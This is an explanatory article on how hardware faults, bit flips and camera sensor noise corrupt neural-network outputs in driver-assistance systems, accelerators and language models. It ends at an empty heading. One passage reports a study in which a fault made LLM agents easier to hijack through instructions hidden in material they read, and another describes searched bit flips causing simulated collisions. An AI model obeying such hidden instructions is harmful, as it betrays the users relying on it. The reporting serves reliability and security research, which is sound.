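# Hardware faults and sensor noise as causes of wrong outputs in safety-critical neural networks

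## What are hardware faults, sensor noise and attacks?

A neural network is a program that computes its answer using a large set of learned numbers, called weights. Carmakers and satellite builders use neural networks to turn sensor readings into decisions, and some of those decisions are wrong for reasons unrelated to how well the network was trained. A hardware fault is a physical defect or disturbance in a chip that can make it store or compute a wrong value. Sensor noise is unwanted random variation that a camera, a lidar (a laser range-finder) or another sensor adds to its measurements. Faults and noise are accidental, but an attacker can cause similar errors deliberately, either by computing a change to the input that makes the network err (an adversarial perturbation) or by flipping particular bits in the chip's memory (chosen bit flips).

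### One camera frame, from lens to steering wheel

Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from the company comma.ai, is a convenient example because its developers publish how it works. According to *How Does openpilot Work?*, comma.ai's account as of 2021, one program reads the road camera and passes the picture to a second program. The second program corrects the picture for the angle at which the owner mounted the device on the windscreen, then runs it through a large network whose outputs include a desired path, the lane lines and the cars ahead. A planner takes the path, combines the network's estimate of the car in front with radar, and works out how much to turn and accelerate over the next few seconds. A control loop, running 100 times a second, converts the plan into commands for that particular model of car.

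Inside the network the picture goes through tens of layers, and most of them do the same simple arithmetic. Each unit in a layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and puts the sum through an activation function:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is another learned constant, and a is the result, called an "activation", which goes to the next layer. A common choice for f is ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged.

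A single frame needs an enormous number of these multiplications. A GPU (graphics processing unit), or a more specialised chip called an accelerator, does many of them at once. Li, Hari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, describe the usual layout: a grid of processing elements, each with a multiplier, an adder and a few small buffers. These elements get their data from a larger shared buffer, which gets it from main memory (DRAM). The chip reuses numbers wherever it can to reduce memory accesses, so a single wrong number in a buffer can enter many products.

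A value can go wrong at three places along this route.

- The input. Noise or a bad connection alters pixel values before the first layer reads them. The next frame brings a fresh picture with fresh noise.
- The stored weights. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, studied openpilot's own network, whose millions of weights sit in DRAM while the car drives. A flipped bit there stays flipped, and distorts frame after frame until something rewrites it.
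- The running computation. An activation or a half-finished sum changes inside the chip. If the disturbance was a passing one, it spoils one calculation; if a multiplier is defective, it can spoil any calculation that uses it.

Other papers classify these faults slightly differently. *AFarePart* (2025), a method for dividing a network among several accelerators, groups bit flips in inputs and intermediate activations as "activation faults", separate from "weight faults".

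### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, which are near-synonyms in everyday speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of the error. The wording is cautious because investigators often never find the cause.

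Suppose a stray neutron hits a memory chip and flips a bit in one of the network's weights. The strike is the fault, and the flipped bit is the error. If the network then gives the planner a lane line half a metre out of place, the network has failed. For the planner, that failure is an external fault, and the same sequence can repeat at the level of the car: the planner may smooth the bad line away, or the car may drift. Because a network can fail thousands of times without the car failing once, anyone who reports a "failure rate" has to say which system's failures they counted.

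The chain can also stop early. A fault that has not yet produced an error is dormant, like a defect in a circuit that no calculation has used. An error can also disappear, for instance when the chip overwrites the wrong value before reading it.

Sensor noise fits this scheme less neatly than a flipped bit does. Avižienis and colleagues list "noisy input lines" among natural faults, which covers a bad cable. But every camera picture contains some noise, including the pictures that a network processes correctly, so calling all noise a fault is too broad. It seems more sensible to treat noise as a normal condition that the designers should have allowed for, and to call it a fault when it exceeds what they allowed for.

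### What goes wrong in a chip, and for how long

The best-known physical cause is radiation. *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026), a study of defective servers at Google, gives the standard explanation. Neutrons from cosmic rays, or alpha particles from the chip's packaging, release electric charge in the silicon, and enough charge in the wrong spot flips a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Engineers call this a soft error. It doesn't damage the chip, and writing the correct value back fixes it.

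Other causes leave lasting damage. Some chips leave the factory with defects that tests missed, partly because testing costs money and can't cover everything. Some have weak structures that fail in the first weeks or months of use. Others wear out as years of current and voltage degrade their transistors and wiring. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026), which covers GPUs that ByteDance used to train language models, found that wrong results often began late in a chip's life because of ageing.

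The simplest lasting defect is a stuck-at fault, in which a point in the circuit stays at 0 or at 1 whatever signal arrives. Timing faults are subtler. A circuit must settle on its answer within one tick of the chip's clock, and a worn transistor or inadequate power supply slows it down. If the answer arrives late, the chip records whatever value is on the wire when the tick ends. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026), a study of faults in GPUs during training, describes how such defects show up only at certain voltages or clock speeds. Temperature also matters. Designers guard against late signals by adding a voltage margin, which means running chips at a higher voltage than they need. According to *The Quest for Reliable AI Accelerators* (2026), a margin set for the worst case removes the timing errors but uses much more energy, while a thinner one lets more wrong bits through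 and lowers the network's accuracy.

Hardware engineers distinguish transient faults, which pass; permanent faults, which last; and intermittent faults, which come and go at the same spot as conditions change. Not everyone uses these terms the same way. Meta (2025), in a post on the reliability of its AI hardware, uses "transient" for errors that reappear under heavy load or heat, which most hardware engineers would call intermittent. Avižienis and colleagues use "intermittent" more broadly, to include one-off particle strikes and hard-to-reproduce software bugs.

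A permanent fault can look intermittent. Vavelidou and colleagues simulated a small processor with one internal signal held permanently on, and ran the same multiplication twice in a row on the same inputs. The first run used a leftover zero and gave the wrong product, but the second was correct. The fault caused an error only when the processor had not yet finished loading one of the numbers. Such intermittent errors are a large part of why defective chips pass testing.

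### Three outcomes

Most faults end in nothing. Take a unit with ReLU that receives the numbers 2 and 3, with weights 1 and −1 stored as 8-bit integers. The sum is −1, so the output is 0. If the lowest bit of the second weight flips, the weight becomes −2, the sum becomes −4, and the output is still 0. Engineers say that the circuit or program has masked the error. If instead the top bit flips, the weight becomes 127 and the output jumps from 0 to 383. (How much a flip matters depends on the bit's position and on the number format.)

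In the second outcome, the system crashes, hangs or raises an error. This may be dangerous in a moving car, but it can at least be detected. A watchdog timer can restart a frozen program. Error-correcting code (ECC), extra bits stored with each word of memory, can correct one flipped bit and usually detect two.

The third outcome is silent data corruption (SDC), in which the system delivers a wrong result with no crash, flag or log entry. ECC is of limited help because it protects numbers only while they are in memory. If a defective multiplier computes the wrong product, the memory stores it with valid check bits. *SDCs in the Wild* lists standard ECC among the protections that missed such errors.

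In a beam test, experimenters put a running chip under an accelerated particle beam to collect many soft errors quickly. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) ran an image classifier on a small commercial board under a proton beam, using the same ten test pictures repeatedly. The work stopped seven times, and recovery took anything from restarting a process to cycling the power. Twice the board kept running but gave wrong answers. In the longer episode, it classified 61 pictures correctly and then labelled the next 39 "bird", although none of the ten pictures showed a bird. The answers kept arriving at the normal pace, one every 23 or 24 milliseconds. The system log, the power readings and a memory test showed nothing unusual, though that test covered only 0.5% of the memory. The episode ended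 when the experimenters' routine reloaded the accelerator on schedule, so nobody knows how long it would have lasted. The experimenters could not establish which component had gone wrong.

Some silent corruptions don't change the network's decision. If its confidence in "truck" slips from 0.93 to 0.91, it can still correctly choose "truck". An SDC that does change the decision is called critical. Researchers differ on which kind they count, and the resulting figures can differ greatly. Li and colleagues, in their main measure, count an SDC only when the network's top-ranked class differs from that of a fault-free run. *Safe-NEureka* (2026), which describes an accelerator for use on board satellites, reports that between 6.5% and 7.6% of the faults injected into the unprotected version led to an "incorrect result". That category covers wrong numbers whether or not they would have changed a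 classification.

Reliability engineers measure failure rates in FIT (failures in time), where one FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. Li and colleagues cite 10 FIT as the ceiling at the strictest level of the car industry's safety standard. At that rate, a single chip would fail about once in 11,400 years of continuous running. But a fleet of a million cars, each with one such chip and driven an hour a day, would have a failure about every 100 days.

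The rate of wrong decisions, in FIT, is the rate at which faults arise multiplied by the propagation probability, which is the chance that a fault changes the network's final decision. If faults arise at 1,000 FIT and one in 200 changes the decision, the rate of wrong decisions is 5 FIT. A quoted FIT figure may refer to either the fault rate or the rate of wrong decisions.

### Drawn at random, or chosen

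Avižienis and colleagues classify each fault from eight viewpoints, including whether it arises inside or outside the system and whether nature or a person caused it. These viewpoints allow 256 combinations, 31 of which they consider likely. One viewpoint is whether a human-made fault has a malicious objective, and they write that "a malicious external fault is an attack". Production defects and faults caused by wear or cosmic rays are natural, so this viewpoint does not apply to them. If a designer reduces a voltage margin too far to save power, the resulting fault is human-made and deliberate but not malicious.

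The taxonomy does not separate accidents from attacks by their physical cause, since intruders may also use radiation, heat or power fluctuations. It gives the example of someone warming a memory chip with a hairdryer so that the resulting errors open a way past the software's security. The flipped bits are the same whether the heat comes from a hairdryer or the weather. Zhao and colleagues likewise use one model of corrupted weights for both soft errors and deliberate tampering.

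The difference lies in how the change gets selected. Write f(x) for the network's decision on input x, and δ for a change to the pixels. (The same reasoning works for bits.) With an accident, nature draws δ from some probability distribution, and the quantity of interest is a probability:

P( f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) )

In an attack, someone searches a set of permitted changes, such as all those too small for a person to see, for any δ that makes f(x + δ) ≠ f(x). One such δ among billions barely affects the probability that random noise changes the output, but it is enough for an attacker who can find it.

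Zhao and colleagues put the number of possible two-bit flips in a production driver-assistance network at over 53 billion. If, for illustration, 1,000 of those pairs would send the car out of its lane, a random double flip would hit one of them about once in 53 million tries, while an attacker with a good search method would need only one try. In their simulated drives, pairs of bits picked at random caused no collisions, while pairs picked by search caused side collisions in 59% of runs, even when the moment of the flip was random.

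Attacks are still not necessarily the larger danger in practice. An attacker needs access to the memory or the camera's view, and usually some knowledge of the network. Neutrons can flip bits without either, and they reach every car on the road. Engineers can also estimate how often neutrons cause failures. They count flips under a beam, scale the count to natural radiation, and multiply by the propagation probability to get a rate in FIT. They can't do the same for attacks, because they would need to know how often somebody will try and how likely the attempt is to succeed. The chance of success depends on the attacker's skill at searching for an effective attack, and it can change as soon as someone publishes a better method.

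## How does one flipped bit change a network's answer?

The damage depends first on which bit flips, because the bits of a stored number are worth very different amounts. Most networks hold their weights and activations as floating-point numbers, the binary version of scientific notation. The standard 32-bit kind (float32) has three fields: one sign bit, eight bits for the exponent e (a whole number from 0 to 255), and 23 bits for the mantissa, the digits after the binary point. Apart from a few special patterns, the value is

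± 1.mantissa × 2^(e − 127)

A weight of 0.5 is 1.0 × 2⁻¹, so its e is 126, or 01111110 in binary. If the leading 0 flips to 1, e becomes 254 and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. The table shows the effect of flipping some other bits. It also covers two 16-bit formats, float16, which has five exponent bits, and bfloat16, which has eight exponent bits and a very short mantissa.

| Bit that flips in a weight of 0.5 | float32 | float16 | bfloat16 |
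|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 32,768 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.002 | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Top mantissa bit | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.50000006 | 0.5005 | 0.504 |

Only a flip in the top exponent bit can make a weight enormous. In float32 and bfloat16, that flip multiplies or divides the weight by 2¹²⁸; in float16, the factor is 2¹⁶, or 65,536. The weight grows if the bit was 0 and shrinks if it was 1. Any float32 weight smaller than 2 in magnitude has a stored exponent e of 127 or less, so its top bit is 0 and the flip makes it larger. Nearly all trained weights are that small. If the weight is between 1 and 2, the flip produces a pattern that the format reserves for infinity or "not a number". A weight of 2 or more in magnitude has a 1 in the top bit, so the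 flip shrinks it to practically zero, which effectively removes one connection out of millions.

In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped single bits in the registers of a real GPU. One flip caused such a jump, turning a value of about 0.2 into about 6.8 × 10³⁷, which is 0.2 × 2¹²⁸.

Quantised networks store weights as small integers, often 8 bits, and multiply them by a scale that the whole layer shares. Suppose the largest weight in a layer is 1 and the scale is 1/127. Then a weight of 0.5 is stored as 64, or 01000000 in binary. The top bit is worth −128, so flipping it turns 64 into −64 and the weight into about −0.5. This changes the weight by about 1, the size of the layer's largest weight, which is the most that any single flip can change it.

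In *From Arithmetic to Logic*, Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026) derive the expected error for each number format. If every bit flips with a small probability p, a B-bit integer weight has a mean squared error of about p(4^B − 1)/3, in squared integer steps. That is 21,845p for 8 bits and 85p for 4 bits, but an 8-bit step is about 16 times smaller than a 4-bit step in the same layer. Relative to the layer's largest weight, the two errors are therefore almost equal, and integers of both lengths are protected because they have no exponent.

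The scale is vulnerable because it is usually a floating-point number, and a flip in its exponent rescales every weight in the layer. Random flips seldom hit it, though. For a layer with a million 8-bit weights, a 32-bit scale and one shared 8-bit offset, the formula of Bacellar and colleagues predicts that about one flip in 200,000 will hit the scale or offset.

### What the layers hide and what they pass on

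Suppose a flipped bit has changed the weight from 0.5 to 1.7 × 10³⁸. The unit multiplies this weight by an incoming activation. If the activation is zero, which is common because ReLU in the previous layer outputs many zeros, the product is also zero and the error has no effect for that input. Otherwise the sum becomes enormous and ReLU passes it on unchanged.

If the weight had been −0.5, the sum would be hugely negative and ReLU would replace it with zero, so the error could be no larger than the unit's correct output. Activation functions that also have an upper limit, such as the S-shaped sigmoid, limit errors in both directions. When Bacellar and colleagues compared several functions under random bit flips, the networks with ReLU failed first and those with a hard step function lasted longest.

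Many image networks also contain pooling layers that keep only the largest activation in each small patch of the image. These layers discard modest errors in the other activations but keep any error that makes an activation extremely large, which is the most harmful kind.

Normalisation works better against very large activations. It rescales each activation according to the size of those around it, so an enormous one shrinks mostly because of its own size. In the version that language models use, one enormous outlier among 4,096 activations comes out at about 64 (the square root of 4,096), and the others are squeezed together near zero. The later layers no longer receive an extreme value, but they lose most of the information in the correct activations.

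An error that reaches the final class scores changes the network's decision only if it gives a different class the highest score.

Reusing weights can spread an error. An image network applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in the picture, producing a grid called a feature map. A filter that fills a 55 × 55 map uses each of its weights 3,025 times, so one wrong weight can distort the entire map. The next layer's filters usually take all the maps as input, and after that almost every activation is affected. By contrast, a wrong partial sum is used only in the next addition.

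### Four image networks and six number formats

The best-known measurements of these effects come from *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2017), which simulated an accelerator running four image classifiers. ConvNet, with five layers, sorted small pictures into 10 classes. AlexNet and CaffeNet, which are nearly identical and have eight layers each, and NiN, which has twelve, chose among 1,000 classes. The researchers injected one flip per run, with 3,000 flips for each buffer and each latch (a small storage cell between the multipliers and adders). They repeated the latch tests in six number formats.

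Three of the formats were floating-point, with 64, 32 and 16 bits. The other three were fixed-point, which use a set number of bits for the whole-number part and the rest for the fraction. Two of the fixed-point formats had 32 bits. The first used 21 of them for the whole-number part and could represent values up to about 2 million, while the second used 5 and could represent values up to 32. In AlexNet, flips changed the top class in 7.19% of runs with the first format. With the second, the rate was 240 times lower, or about 0.03%.

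In their 2025 retrospective, Li and colleagues put the same gap at 260-fold. They mistakenly describe the two formats as floating-point, with 21 and 5 exponent bits, but the original paper lists both as fixed-point. The gap arises because the highest whole-number bit is worth about a million in the wide format and 16 in the narrow one. In CaffeNet, flipping that bit changed the answer 26.65% of the time in the wide format and 0.22% of the time in the narrow one.

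Li and colleagues concluded that designers should choose a number format with barely enough range, but they say little about the risk of clipping normal values. AlexNet's first-layer values reached almost 700 in fault-free runs, so a format that stops at 32 would clip some of them, and someone has to check how that affects accuracy.

With floating-point numbers, only flips in the high exponent bits changed answers, and flips from 0 to 1 did so more often than flips from 1 to 0, as the arithmetic implies for values that cluster around zero. The shorter exponent of float16 helped NiN a great deal, with 0.28% of flips changing its answer, compared with 1.62% in float32. AlexNet's rate fell only from 0.38% in float32 to 0.32% in float16, so a smaller jump in value doesn't always help much.

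The size of a corrupted value was the clearest sign that it would change the network's answer. In AlexNet with float16, 80% of the corrupted values that changed the answer lay outside the range that the layer produced in normal runs, compared with under 10% of the harmless ones. Range checks, a common protection, rely on this difference.

In AlexNet, ReLU and pooling removed 84% of the errors caused by flipped bits before they reached the last layer. Only about one in eighteen of the errors that did reach it changed the ranking of the output classes.

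The position of the layer mattered only in some networks. AlexNet and CaffeNet normalise after each of their first two layers, and flips in those layers rarely changed the answer. The rate rose in the layers after that and was also high in the last few layers, which are fully connected. Each unit in these layers receives every activation from the previous layer, and an error there acts almost directly on the ranking. NiN has neither these normalisation steps nor fully connected layers, and its rate was roughly the same in all twelve layers. The retrospective presents greater fragility in later layers as a general finding, but it seems safer to say that a flip is dangerous when there is little processing between it and the output.

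To study faults in buffers, Li and colleagues modelled Eyeriss, an accelerator with published dimensions, using 16-bit fixed-point numbers. In AlexNet, 3.17% of bit flips in the buffers that hold filter weights changed the network's answer, compared with 0.06% in the registers that hold partial sums, because the chip reads each filter weight many times and each partial sum once.

ConvNet did far worse, with about 70% of flips in its main buffer changing the answer. That buffer holds 6.1 megabits, so at the assumed 20.5 FIT per megabit, the rate of wrong decisions is about 87 FIT. The car industry's strictest limit is 10 FIT for the whole chip. AlexNet's rate on the same hardware was 0.2 FIT. Li and colleagues attribute this to ConvNet's shallow design and lack of normalisation. The number format probably contributed too. ConvNet's early activations never exceeded about 2, so flipping even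 a whole-number bit worth 16 could produce a value far above the normal range, whereas 16 was small for AlexNet's first layer.

### A defective multiplier spoils every input

The flips described so far were temporary. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults*, simulated permanent faults in a copy of the systolic array inside Google's TPU, an accelerator. The array is a grid of 256 × 256 multiply-and-add units, each holding one weight. Each unit multiplies its weight by the activation passing through, adds the product to a running sum from the unit above, and passes the total down. The finished sum leaves the bottom of each column.

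In one experiment, researchers held wires inside some hardware units at 0 or 1, then ran a speech-recognition network on the faulty hardware. Four faulty units out of 65,536, or 0.006%, reduced the network's accuracy from 74.13% to 39.69%.

A few faulty units can affect many results because each column of the array computes several neurons in every layer. Each hidden layer of that network has 2,000 neurons, so each of the 256 columns computes seven or eight of them in turn. Four faulty units in four different columns therefore affect about 30 sums in every hidden layer, for every input, and all 30 feed into the next layer. The stuck wires often affected the high-order bits of the running sum, and the network's final outputs were much too large. Loading a zero weight into a faulty unit doesn't solve the problem, because the unit can still corrupt the sum it passes down the column.

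It also matters whether a bit sticks at 0 or 1. In *Algorithmic Strategies for Sustainable Reuse of Neural Network Accelerators with Permanent Faults*, Ait Alama and colleagues (2024) simulated stuck bits in weight registers and in the links between units, using float32, float16 and bfloat16. Going by the worked example, a top exponent bit stuck at 0 is harmless in a register that only holds weights below 2. The same bit stuck at 1 would turn a weight of 0.5 into a huge number and a weight of zero into 2.

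Zhang and colleagues argued that passing faults have little effect on overall accuracy compared with permanent ones. That is fair on average, but a flip may still change the answer for the one picture being processed when it occurs. Factory tests can find many permanent faults before a chip is sold, so the 39.69% figure applies to a chip that testers should have rejected or one that broke later.

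### How errors spread in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token based on the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats. Most language models are transformers, which save work by keeping intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in a KV cache. An error can therefore carry over from one token to the next through a wrong token in the text, a corrupted cache, or a corrupted weight that the model keeps using.

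In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) injected single bit flips into three models and tested them on 13 sets of questions. The models had roughly 4 to 9 billion weights each, which is small by current standards. On average, accuracy fell by at most about 5 percentage points, but the loss depended heavily on when the fault occurred. On multiple-choice questions the first token is the answer, so a fault in calculating that token cut one model's score on BoolQ, a yes/no test, from 84.0% to 79.4%. A fault in a later token did not lower the score.

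In longer answers, early errors were harder to recover from than late ones. Huang and colleagues took one arithmetic problem and injected 100 faults at every fourth token. At most positions, the model still got the right answer nearly every time. At two positions it failed in up to 10% of runs, and the researchers suspect that those tokens were numbers the rest of the calculation depended on. When the model wrote code, flipped weights did more harm than temporary errors, because the model used the bad weight for every token it produced. On one set of programming tasks, the average score fell from 42.4% without faults to 40.2% with a temporary error while the model was reading the prompt, and to 38.2% with a flipped weight.

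The top exponent bit was again the worst. Flipping it in float16 lowered the BoolQ score to 62.8%, while flips elsewhere left it at 80% or more. Huang and colleagues rank the formats from most to least robust as quantised integers, float16, float32 and bfloat16. Flipping the top exponent bit changes a value by a factor of 2¹²⁸ in both float32 and bfloat16, but a random flip has a 1 in 16 chance of hitting that bit in bfloat16 and a 1 in 32 chance in float32. This ranking is per flip. A bfloat16 model occupies half the memory of a float32 model and should collect half as many flips, so over a year of use the two should be about equally affected.

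Researchers disagree about which layers are most fragile. Huang and colleagues found that the last three or four blocks were the most vulnerable to errors. Within the final block, the most vulnerable step was down_proj, which compresses a long list of activations into a shorter one. They think this compression concentrates errors. Another possible reason is that few steps follow it to dilute them. Chai and colleagues tested six models from three families and found that the output layer, which turns the last activations into token scores, was the most fragile component and normalisation the sturdiest. But in one Llama model, the first block had by far the highest error rate.

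Chai and colleagues recorded any change in a token, whereas Huang and colleagues recorded wrong answers. An early flip may well change a reply's wording more often than its answer.

Chai and colleagues also saw errors caused by wrong memory addresses, which can't be seen in experiments on weights and activations alone. Of 200 silent corruptions they traced, 89% came from wrong numbers and 11% from wrong addresses. In one case, the GPU computed the correct value but wrote it to the wrong place.

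A flipped bit changes a network's output much more often than it changes the answer. Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *LM-Fix*, injected 500,000 random single flips into a Llama model with 8-bit floating-point weights, and over 97% of them altered the raw numbers in its final layer. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, studied the KV cache of a server that keeps one copy of a shared prompt, so every user whose request begins with that prompt reads the same flipped bit. They flipped only sign bits and top mantissa bits, which hardly ever mattered in the image networks. Many replies changed, but with the mantissa flip, only about 2% of the changes on a programming test turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 59% on short trivia questions. A changed program can still be correct because there are many ways to write it, whereas a trivia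 question usually has only one correct name or date.

A model acting as an agent, which calls software tools and reads the results, may detect its own mistakes. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues compared more than 4,300 runs with a fault to 2,400 without one in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026). Each fault flipped two random bits in one weight, because error-correcting memory would repair a single flip. Their main model, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 71.4% on smart-home tasks with a fault and 75.6% without one.

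On a set of tasks with several steps, some faults made the model repeat a single token until it ran out of space, and it never recovered. It recovered from about a quarter of its badly formed tool calls. In some cases it detected that the intended change hadn't happened, and in others it checked its call against the tool's specification and found the mismatch. Other errors were fluent, well-formed actions that were wrong, such as a misread number, and these are harder to detect because nothing in their form shows the mistake.

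Rubey and colleagues also tested whether faults made the agents easier to hijack with instructions hidden in the material they read. On average, they did not. But when the researchers kept in place one random fault that had caused a hijacking, the hijacking rate across the whole test rose from 31% to 43%, and the model did its ordinary work as well as before. Because they chose that fault for its harmful effect, the result shows that a random flip can make hijacking easier but doesn't show how often this happens.

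### Networks without multiplication

Much of the damage described in this section comes from multiplying by a number that can become almost arbitrarily large. Bacellar and colleagues compared ordinary networks with lookup-table networks, which don't multiply. Each unit in a lookup-table network reads a few bits, say six, as an address and outputs the bit stored there. A flip in the table changes the unit's output for only one of the 64 possible input patterns, while a flipped weight can change the sum for every input where the activation it multiplies isn't zero.

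On four small tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits and spoken keywords, the floating-point networks collapsed when about one bit in 100,000 had flipped. Networks with one-bit weights stayed usable up to about one in 1,000. The lookup networks lost around 2 percentage points of accuracy when a tenth of their bits were flipped, and 8 points when a fifth were.

Part of the collapse probably occurs because larger networks receive more flips. At one flip per 100,000 bits, a digit-recognising network with 1,024 hidden units lost nearly 40 points of accuracy, while one with 64 hidden units lost very little. Bacellar and colleagues attribute this to errors adding up across each unit's many inputs. But the larger network has about 813,000 weights and should receive around eight flips in top exponent bits, while the smaller one has about 51,000 and would receive none roughly half the time.

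Their calculations assume that bits flip independently, but with real defects they often don't. The lookup networks also start with slightly lower accuracy on some tasks, and Bacellar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that these networks can replace a large image network or a transformer.

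## How does sensor noise change a network's answer?

Sensor noise alters almost every pixel of every picture by a small, constantly changing amount, whereas a bit flip usually corrupts one number in a network that is otherwise working normally. Despite the noise, the network usually gives the same answer as it would for a noise-free picture. How often the answer changes depends largely on how much light the camera collected.

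### Counting electrons

A camera sensor is a grid of light-sensitive cells, roughly one per pixel. During an exposure, photons hit each cell and release electrons. The camera measures the charge and converts it into a pixel value. This process introduces four kinds of noise.

Shot noise comes from the light itself. Photons arrive at random, so two identical exposures rarely free the same number of electrons in a sensor cell. The number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. If a cell collects 100 electrons on average, about two exposures in three will give between 90 and 110. *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* (2021) points out that even a perfect sensor would have shot noise.

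Heat also frees electrons, which are indistinguishable in the sensor's output from those freed by light. This "dark current" signal grows with exposure time and differs from pixel to pixel. The current roughly doubles with every 9°C of warming in a silicon sensor near room temperature, according to the formula in *Physics-Guided Rectified Flow for Low-light RAW Image Enhancement* (2025). A camera can subtract the average dark signal but not its random variation.

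Read noise comes from the circuits that measure the charge. It is typically a few electrons and about the same in bright and dark scenes. Finally, the camera rounds each measurement to a whole number of steps, which adds quantisation noise. This noise has a standard deviation of about 0.29 steps and is usually small enough to ignore.

Because these errors are independent, their variances (squared standard deviations) add up. Leaving out quantisation, the signal-to-noise ratio of a pixel is

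SNR = N / √(N + D + r²)

where N is the number of electrons from light, D the number from dark current, and r the read noise in electrons. Take a cold sensor with r = 5 and D = 0:

- At N = 10,000, the ratio is 10,000/√10,025, or about 100.
- At N = 100, it is 100/√125, or about 8.9.
- At N = 10, it is 10/√35, or about 1.7.

By photographic convention, a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 is excellent and 10 is acceptable. In bright light nearly all the noise is shot noise, so a better sensor would hardly help. When the signal is only ten electrons, read noise matters more, and without it the ratio would be 3.2.

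EMVA, the European trade association for machine vision, publishes a standard procedure for measuring a camera's dark noise, gain and quantum efficiency (the share of photons that free an electron). Engineers can use these measurements to predict this kind of noise for a given camera and scene.

### A pedestrian at night

A sunlit road can produce thousands of electrons per pixel, while a pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road may produce perhaps ten. Suppose the pedestrian's coat produces 10 electrons per pixel and the road behind it produces 15. With read noise of r = 5 electrons, the random error in comparing one coat pixel with one road pixel is about 8.7 electrons, more than the actual difference of 5. Averaging 100 pixels on each side reduces the error to about 0.9 electrons, so the coat stands out clearly from the road.

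A network's filters add up many pixels, which averages out some of the noise, so a network can find a large, nearby person in a very noisy picture. This helps less when the person is farther away. If the car's headlamps are the only light, doubling the distance to a pedestrian cuts both the light per pixel and the number of pixels the pedestrian covers to about a quarter. A longer exposure would collect more light but blur anything that moves. Raising the gain, which brightens the picture electronically, amplifies the shot noise along with the signal.

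*Making the Discrete Continuous* (Pais, Faccio and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a strong detector finds people as the light fades. Its score, mean average precision (mAP), runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real people that the detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. The score also depends on how accurately the detector draws the box around each person, which makes it stricter.

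On real photographs, the score barely seemed to depend on light. It was 0.32 for the most dimly lit group of people and 0.28 for the most brightly lit. But the dimmest group ranged from 3 to 34 electrons per pixel, which could hide failures at the bottom of the range. Pais and colleagues therefore started with pictures of 500 well-lit people and computed darker versions, with the noise the camera would have produced.

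| Electrons per pixel | mAP, gain unchanged | mAP, gain raised to compensate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,280 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 101 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 25 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| 11 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

With the gain unchanged, the detector found nobody at 3 electrons. With the gain raised, as a camera on automatic settings would do, it kept about two-thirds of its daylight score. The shot noise was the same in both cases, so most of the collapse happened because the pictures were darker than those the detector had trained on. Rounding may also have contributed, since a dark picture at low gain uses few of the available digital levels. A network could in principle learn to correct for brightness, but Pais and colleagues note that this one had not, despite being trained on raw sensor data.

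In the real photographs, size affected the score more than light did. People whose boxes covered less than about 120 × 120 pixels scored 0.11, compared with 0.36 for the next size group and 0.57 for the largest.

### From noisy pixels to a changed answer

The first layer adds up many pixels, and random errors in different pixels partly cancel, as a later section explains. The remaining noise then reaches ReLU. If a unit's correct sum is 0 and noise with standard deviation σ disturbs it, ReLU sets negative sums to 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the unit's average output rises from 0 to about 0.4σ. This happens across the whole feature map and can look like faint texture. Later layers can't remove it by averaging, because these errors are never negative and so don't cancel.

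Sensor noise usually lowers a network's confidence without changing its decision. Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian whenever its confidence exceeds 0.5, and noise makes the confidence vary from frame to frame with a standard deviation of 0.05. A pedestrian detected with an average confidence of 0.9 stays well above the threshold, but one at 0.55 falls below it in about 16% of frames, or roughly five times a second at 30 frames per second. Small, distant and half-hidden objects tend to sit near the threshold, so their detections flicker or disappear first.

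*Albireo* (2026), a method for detecting objects in video on small devices, shows how one missed frame can hide an object for several frames. Many systems use a tracker to link detections over time. If the tracker deletes an object after one missed frame, it has to treat the next detection as a new object and may wait for several more detections before reporting it. *Albireo* avoids this by continuing to track an object that was recently detected with high confidence for up to two missed frames.

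Such smoothing works well against noise that changes with each frame. If each frame independently has a 16% chance of a miss, the chance of five misses in a row is about one in 10,000. Smoothing helps much less against dirt on the lens, which can hide the same object in all five frames.

Sensor noise also causes errors at a very different rate from bit flips. Suppose noise makes a network miss an object in one frame per million. At 20 frames per second, that is one miss every 14 hours, or about 72 million FIT, compared with a limit of 10 FIT for the chip. Most of these misses are harmless because the next frame corrects them, so a rate per frame is of little use unless we also know how long the misses last and which objects they affect.

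### ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P

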